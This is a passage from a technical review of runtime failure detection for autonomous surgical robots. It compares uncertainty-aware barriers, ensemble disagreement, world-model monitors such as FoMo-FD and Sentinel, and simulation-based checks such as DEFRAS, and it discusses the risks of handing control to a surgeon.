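A fixed barrier has the same size whether the robot can predict its own movements well or badly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, adjusted it for a robot that holds the surgeon's camera. The robot has to keep the instrument inside a circle of radius $r$ in the image. A Gaussian process learns how the camera arm's actual movements differ from the predicted ones and estimates the remaining uncertainty $\sigma$. The controller shrinks the permitted circle accordingly:

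$$h_\sigma = (r-\beta\sigma)^2 - \|s-s_c\|^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the instrument's predicted position, $s_c$ is the centre of the image, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. With a radius of 200 pixels and $\beta = 2$, an uncertainty of 10 pixels leaves a radius of 180, while an uncertainty of 40 pixels leaves only 120. The camera therefore starts to follow the instrument earlier when its movements are harder to predict.

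In a simulation with errors in the arm's geometry, the instrument stayed in view 61.7% of the time without a barrier, 99.0% with a fixed one and 99.98% with the full method. The full method's mean tracking error was 77% lower than the fixed barrier's. However, the full method also used the Gaussian process to correct the camera's movements, so the comparison does not show how much the wider margin contributed.

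Wang and colleagues then tested the method on a commercial Toumai surgical robot, with three balls sewn to a surgical drape in place of lymph nodes. The instruments and their target stayed in view 99.92% of the time. On the first part of the task, a controller that constantly followed the instruments did equally well but moved the camera about 20 times as much, which made the image unsteady.

A similar margin could limit how far a robot pulls tissue when its models disagree. It would not help if the models all agree despite a hidden stiff attachment, because the low uncertainty would leave the margin narrow.

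### Different responses to noise and model error

A single uncertainty score cannot show whether the robot needs a better image or a more careful movement. Kumar and colleagues detected noise and model error separately in a simulation of a robot arm lifting a cube. To detect noise, they measured how far an observation lay from the normal range. To detect model error, they trained five networks to predict the effect of each movement and compared the average prediction with what happened. They included noisy observations in the training data so that noise alone would not look like a change in the cube.

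When the observation looked noisy, the robot averaged five new readings. When the cube responded unexpectedly, the robot made its movements 30% smaller. For comparison, the researchers tested a combined alarm that triggered both responses whenever either signal was high. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

| Condition | No response | Combined alarm | Separate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
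| Normal | 100% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 63.8% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Cube twice as heavy | 72.4% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| Both problems | 44.6% | 59.4% | 80.4% |

With the heavier cube, responding to the combined alarm gave slightly worse results than not responding. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the system correcting observations that were already accurate.

The improvement under noise would probably be smaller in surgery, because the simulator could take new readings of exactly the same state with independent errors. In surgery, smoke or a reflection can distort five consecutive images in the same way. The distinction is still useful there. If the lens is smeared, it needs cleaning, and the surgeon may not need to take over the instrument. If the image is clear but the tissue barely moves when the robot pulls, a smaller test pull or a handover to the surgeon makes more sense.

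### Handover as a risk of its own

A person who has only been watching a robot needs time to work out what it was doing, what it is holding and why the alarm went off. If this takes six seconds and the gripper keeps moving at 5 mm per second, the gripper travels another 30 mm. The robot should therefore normally stop before it hands over control, and the alarm has to come early enough to allow for the person's delay.

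Stopping the robot leaves the tissue under tension. In the spring example with the stiff anchor, the gripper has travelled 20 mm and pulls with 1.5 newtons. If the surgeon's handle is open when the surgeon takes control, the gripper may open too and the flap may snap back. If the handle points in a different direction from the instrument, the instrument may turn suddenly. The software should align the handle and instrument before connecting them. Moving the gripper back by 10 mm would halve the force, but could be dangerous if the tissue is holding a needle or covering a bleeding vessel.

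The surgical tests provide little evidence about these risks. Empleo and colleagues' experiments included no handovers. In Thompson and colleagues' bench trials, the person completed every task handed over after an alarm, but this does not show how quickly they understood the situation or how hard the tissue was pulled in the meantime. Excised chicken also does not bleed as living tissue can. A more informative trial would measure surgeons' takeover times and the force on the tissue, with alarms rare enough that the surgeons do not expect one in every run.

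Frequent false alarms can also make surgeons slower to take over. In the cost rule, the miss rate depends only on the signal, but a correct alarm that the surgeon ignores has the same result as a missed failure. The best threshold may therefore be higher than the one the rule gives.

The robot should have to meet a stricter condition to resume control than to keep it. If it hands over when the variance rises above 1 and resumes as soon as the variance falls below 1, small fluctuations could cause control to pass back and forth every few seconds. Requiring the variance to stay below a lower limit, such as 0.5, for several consecutive images would prevent this. The surgeon loses some time if the robot resumes late, but resuming too early may cause another failure and another handover. The surgeon should also confirm the return, since low disagreement does not prove that the original problem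 has gone.

Thompson and colleagues' later system learned when to return control, but a threshold calibrated only on uninterrupted runs may not suit a run that resumes after a surgeon has intervened. The surgeon may have changed the grasp or cut an attachment, so the two kinds of run are no longer exchangeable. The calibration set should therefore include successful runs in which a person took over and then returned control. Empleo and colleagues suggest also training the policies on the surgeon's corrections. This would change the policies and how much they usually disagree, so the team would have to recalibrate the alarm.

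## Do monitors that watch the tissue catch failures that disagreement misses?

Ensemble disagreement measures how much the policies' proposed movements differ, but a robot can also fail while carrying out a movement. Five networks may agree on the right 10 mm pull, but the gripper can slip off the flap after 4 mm, or slack in the cables can send the instrument somewhere else. Such a failure affects the ensemble only through the next image, and if that image looks ordinary, the policies agree again.

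Huang and colleagues tested a disagreement alarm with three policies, and their results support part of this objection. When they made a needle or ring slide in the grip of a simulated instrument, the alarm caught none of the 40 failures. When they changed how the arm executed its commands, the alarm caught 3 of 20. But it caught 19 of 20 dropped needles and 15 of 20 dropped rings, probably because the training data rarely showed an empty gripper at that stage of the task. The alarm therefore seems to miss execution errors mainly when the image still resembles the training data.

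### Erratic failures and failures to make progress

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, distinguish two ways a policy can fail. In an erratic failure, its successive plans contradict each other. For example, the robot starts to carry the tissue past a clamp on the right, then switches to the left, then back again. In a failure to make progress, the plans are consistent but do not achieve the task, as when a gripper keeps pulling at a flap that is stitched down. An error shared by all the members of an ensemble would usually cause a failure to make progress.

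Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind. The policy plans $h$ steps ahead, carries out the first $k$ and then plans again, so two successive plans overlap for $h-k$ steps. The first detector samples many versions of each plan, measures the distance $D$ between the two sets over the overlap, and adds up these distances during the run:

$$\eta = \sum_i D(\text{plan}_i,\ \text{plan}_{i+1}).$$

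The first detector compares sets of plans because a policy with two good routes may output "right" in one sample and "left" in the next without having changed. The second detector uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to assess from a video of the run whether the robot is on course to finish in time.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on general-purpose robots. In simulated tasks where the policies mostly failed to make progress, the first detector caught 44% of failures. Using both detectors caught 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. When a physical robot pushed a chair, the first detector caught 8 of 10 failures, the second caught 9, and the two together caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

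The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that makes no progress rarely needs urgent help. In surgery, however, a robot pulling at a fixed flap makes no progress while the force on the tissue keeps rising.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which also describes Sentinel, acknowledges that the two categories may not cover every failure. A slipping grasp fits neither well, because the policy's plans can be both consistent and correct.

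### Comparing the image with the command

Huang and colleagues' proposed monitor, FoMo-FD, checks whether the camera image changes as it should after a command. It relies on a world model, a network that learns how observations normally change when the robot acts. The researchers trained it only on successful demonstrations by one operator, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each physical one.

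A general-purpose image network and a compression step first reduce each image to 2,048 numbers. The world model receives four past images and the four commands that followed them, which cover about 0.4 seconds on the physical robot. It then scores the image that the camera recorded after the last of these commands:

1. During training, the program draws 2,048 random numbers from a normal distribution and imagines a straight line from them to the numbers that describe the real final image.
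2. The network learns the direction and speed of travel along such lines, given the past images and the commands. Following these directions forwards turns random numbers into a plausible final image.
3. During a run, the program starts from the image the camera has just recorded and follows the directions backwards.
4. It measures how far from the centre of the normal distribution it ends up. The score is the squared distance, and a high score means that the image is an unlikely result of those commands.

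Huang and colleagues call this inverse transport. If the result were a single number and the network were perfectly trained, the score would be the squared number of standard deviations between the observed result and the usual one. The following example compares this score with two others that a world model can provide. Suppose a command usually moves a point on the tissue by 4 mm.

| Usual movement | Observed | Model's uncertainty | Prediction error | Inverse-transport score |
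|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ± 0.5 mm | 4 mm | 0.5 mm | 0 mm | 0 |
| 4 ± 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 0.5 mm | 3 mm | 36 |
| 4 ± 2 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 2.25 |

The uncertainty is the same in the first two rows, although the gripper has probably slipped in the second. The prediction error is the same in the last two rows, although a 1 mm movement is much less surprising for the more variable tissue. Only the inverse-transport score distinguishes the likely slip from both other cases.

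### Results for four tasks and two cameras

The simulated tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. A physical dVRK retracted synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt. Each task had a fixed camera and one on the instrument's wrist. The researchers used successful runs to set a separate conformal threshold for each view.

Of the 320 failures in the test, 90 occurred naturally, and the researchers induced the rest, for example by opening the gripper, restraining the tissue or adding artificial blood to the images. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD's main model caught 306 failures (95.6%) and raised two false alarms in 80 runs (2.5%). Across four training runs with different random seeds, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false-alarm rate 4.7%, so the main model was a little better than average. Two false alarms in 80 runs are also compatible with a true rate between 0.3%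 and 8.7%.

The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| What the alarm scores | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 46.2% / 0.0% | 95.6% / 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the commands | 46.9% / 2.5% | 83.4% / 3.8% |
| Same world model, prediction error | 23.4% / 1.2% | 19.7% / 7.5% |
| Same world model, uncertainty | 1.6% / 1.2% | 4.1% / 0.0% |
| Unusual current observation (logpZO) | 47.2% / 2.5% | 61.9% / 2.5% |
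| Unusual current image (random network distillation) | 25.0% / 1.2% | 42.2% / 2.5% |
| Vision-language model | 20.3% / 12.5% | 17.8% / 16.2% |

Two more alarms used the outputs of policies that received both camera views. The disagreement alarm caught 32.2% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The other alarm measured the spread (entropy) of one policy's sampled movements and caught 29.4% of failures with no false alarms.

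With the wrist camera, the choice of score mattered more than the world model. FoMo-FD still caught 83.4% of failures without the commands, so most of its success came from the images. As expected, the commands helped when the arm executed its movements wrongly. FoMo-FD caught all 20 of those failures with the commands and 11 without them.

The fixed camera was much less useful for small objects. With it, FoMo-FD caught none of the 40 insecure grasps and none of the 20 dropped rings. This matters because an endoscope usually films from some distance and surgical instruments do not normally carry their own cameras. When the researchers chose each threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms, FoMo-FD caught 48.8% of failures with the fixed camera, while the entropy of a single policy's movements caught 54.1%.

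### Tissue retraction

Retraction gave better results. The table shows how many of ten failures each alarm caught.

| Failure | FoMo-FD, fixed | FoMo-FD, wrist | Unusual observation, wrist | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper loses the tissue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Tissue restrained | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tissue displaced | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Stray needle in the scene | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

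Restrained tissue is the case most like the hidden attachments in earlier sections. When three policies agree on a pull and the flap does not follow, there is no reason to expect them to disagree, but the flap's lack of movement is clearly visible in the image.

For retraction, though, a world model may not be necessary. The alarm for unusual observations caught as many failures as FoMo-FD with the wrist camera, and neither raised a false alarm. FoMo-FD without the commands caught all 40 failures. The researchers induced all of these failures, because the policy succeeded in all 20 undisturbed retractions. A gradual failure on real tissue, such as a flap that moves most of the way and then stops, may be harder to detect.

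### How fair is the comparison with disagreement?

The study allows a direct comparison because its baselines included a policy ensemble, which performed clearly worse. But this result applies to one version of the signal, the change in disagreement over a very short interval. Huang and colleagues did not report testing raw disagreement or a larger ensemble.

The gap between FoMo-FD and disagreement also depends on the mix of failures. Adding up the published counts by type shows that disagreement caught 48 of the 90 natural failures (53%) and 55 of the 230 induced ones (24%). With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 88% of the natural failures and 99% of the induced ones. A test with a larger share of natural failures would therefore have shown a smaller gap.

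The rule for counting detections favours monitors that watch the outcome. An alarm counted only if the score was above the threshold at or after the moment the failure began, and the researchers reported earlier alarms separately. If disagreement rose above the threshold two seconds before the gripper lost the tissue, then fell back below it before the loss, the run would count as a missed failure. This is a sensible test of failure detection, but it excludes early warnings, which are the main reason to measure disagreement.

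### What a one-second delay means for tissue

FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, counting only the failures it caught. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost the tissue, 0.34 seconds when the tissue was restrained, and just over a second when the tissue was displaced or a stray needle appeared.

The danger of a delayed alarm depends on whether the force is rising. A gripper that has lost the flap no longer pulls on the tissue, so a second's delay may do little harm. If the flap is stuck, a gripper moving at 5 mm per second travels another 5 mm in that second. In the spring example, this adds about 0.25 newtons with both springs soft, 0.38 newtons with a stiff anchor, and 0.75 newtons with both springs stiff. At the average delay for restrained tissue, the increases would be about a third as large. All of these figures are for a robot that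 stops as soon as the alarm goes off.

Force can also rise before a failure is visible in the image. Three annotators marked the start of each failure on the physical robot, separately for each camera view, so the delay excludes any time when the tissue was already under strain but looked normal. If the tissue is uniformly stiffer, a monitor that uses only images has nothing to detect.

A force signal would help here. *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025) reports that a retraction system with force information was three times as successful as one without it, and 3.5 times as successful on an unfamiliar sample of different stiffness. The system with force information also pulled more gently in both cases.

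### Comparing the tissue with a simulation

*Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery*, by Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues, describes DEFRAS, a system that compares the tissue with a physical simulation instead of a learned one. DEFRAS plans a retraction before the operation and runs a finite-element model of the tissue alongside the robot. A depth camera records the real surface, and DEFRAS computes the median distance between nearest points on the real and simulated surfaces. It then subtracts the distance measured before the grasp to remove constant alignment errors.

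The response depends on the size of the mismatch. Above 2 mm, the robot halves its speed and a neural network re-estimates where the tissue is attached. Above 4 mm, the robot also stops and makes a new plan. Above 6 mm, it stops and needs a person to intervene. DEFRAS can therefore correct its model as well as raise an alarm. In the spring example, a model that wrongly assumed a soft anchor would misplace the target by 2.5 mm after a 10 mm pull. A mismatch of that size over most of the surface would trigger an update.

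The monitor might miss a mismatch in a small area, because the median error can stay low when fewer than half of the points are affected. For example, a hidden band could hold down a corner of the flap while the median stayed below 2 mm.

DEFRAS also limits force, but it has no force sensor. Its simulation estimates the force from an assumed tissue stiffness of 3 kilopascals, and the program updates only the attachments. If the tissue were uniformly stiffer, the simulated and observed surfaces would still match, but the force estimate would be too low. Tagliabue and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 newtons, twice the median force in their simulated retractions, rather than at a measured threshold for tissue damage.

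In simulation, DEFRAS exposed the hidden region in 13 of 16 cases in which the model began with the wrong attachments. An earlier version without the preoperative plan, monitoring or updates succeeded in 11. On silicone sheets with the physical dVRK, eight of nine runs reached the 80% exposure target. The ninth reached 71%, although its model had the correct attachments from the start and the monitor never triggered an update. This run suggests that a plan can fall short even when the tissue behaves much as predicted, so a robot also needs to check whether it has reached the goal.

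### A world model's own uncertainty

Other monitors raise an alarm when a world model's prediction of what will happen next is uncertain. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of successful runs in which a technician steered a two-armed robot to handle cables in a data centre. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number that describes the next image, and the monitor uses the average standard deviation as its uncertainty score.

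Ward and colleagues' uncertainty score correctly classified 95.1% of failures and 87.9% of successful runs on average, while the same model's prediction error caught 87.5% of failures. When Huang and colleagues adapted the idea, uncertainty did worse than prediction error, catching 4.1% of failures in the wrist view compared with 19.7%. These results are hard to reconcile, but the two studies calculated uncertainty differently. Huang and colleagues used 16 samples from their own model, which does not predict standard deviations directly. Ward and colleagues also had only nine failed runs, most of them dropped cables. Even a monitor that caught all nine could miss up to 28% of failures in the long run.

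The example shows why uncertainty could be useful as an early signal. The uncertainty score rose quickly while the grippers still held a cable that the robot then dropped. It also rose during attempts to grasp a cable that the technician abandoned, although nothing had failed, because such attempts were rare in the training data.

*Foresight* (2026) also uses a world model's predicted image features, but it trains a separate detector on runs labelled as successes or failures. Unlike FoMo-FD, it therefore needs recorded failures. According to the paper, large pretrained world models may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. FoMo-FD could keep up with about ten images per second, so a smaller model may be fast enough.

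### Combining early and late signals

The main reason to combine the two approaches is timing. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that monitors inside a policy can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but engineers have to refit them for each policy. Monitors that watch the execution can work with different policies but detect a failure only after something has gone wrong.

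For DeformerNet, a camera monitor could check the tissue during each movement, when the ensemble makes no new predictions. If disagreement is high before a pull, the robot might try a small test pull first. If the flap fails to follow the gripper, the robot should stop at once. FoMo-FD would first need recordings of this robot's successful runs, because DeformerNet learned from simulated point clouds instead of camera images.

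Huang and colleagues did not combine FoMo-FD with the ensemble, but their counts for each type of failure limit what an alarm triggered by either signal could have achieved:

| FoMo-FD's camera | FoMo-FD alone | With disagreement added | False alarms, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.2% | 62.5–65.9% | 2.5% |
| Wrist | 95.6% | 95.6–97.2% | 3.8–5.0% |

Disagreement could have caught at most five more failures with the wrist camera, but it would have caught at least 52 more with the fixed camera, mainly dropped objects and insecure grasps that were hard to detect from a distance. However, the policies in the ensemble also used the wrist camera, so a robot with only an endoscope might gain less from disagreement.

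They did test FoMo-FD combined with the alarm for unusual observations. With the fixed camera, this raised detection from 46.2% to 64.1% without any false alarms. With the wrist camera, detection rose to 97.2% and false alarms to 3.8%. Requiring both of FoMo-FD's camera views to exceed their thresholds had the opposite effect, eliminating false alarms but lowering detection to 45.6%.

Outside surgery, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines a score for unusual observations with one for uncertain actions, and reports earlier and more accurate predictions than existing methods. Sentinel's results also favour using different detectors together. No published study seems to have tested an ensemble's early disagreement together with a later check of the tissue on a surgical robot. Such a test would need to record both signals during the same runs on animal tissue,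 count the warnings that come before a failure, and measure the force on the tissue when the robot stops.
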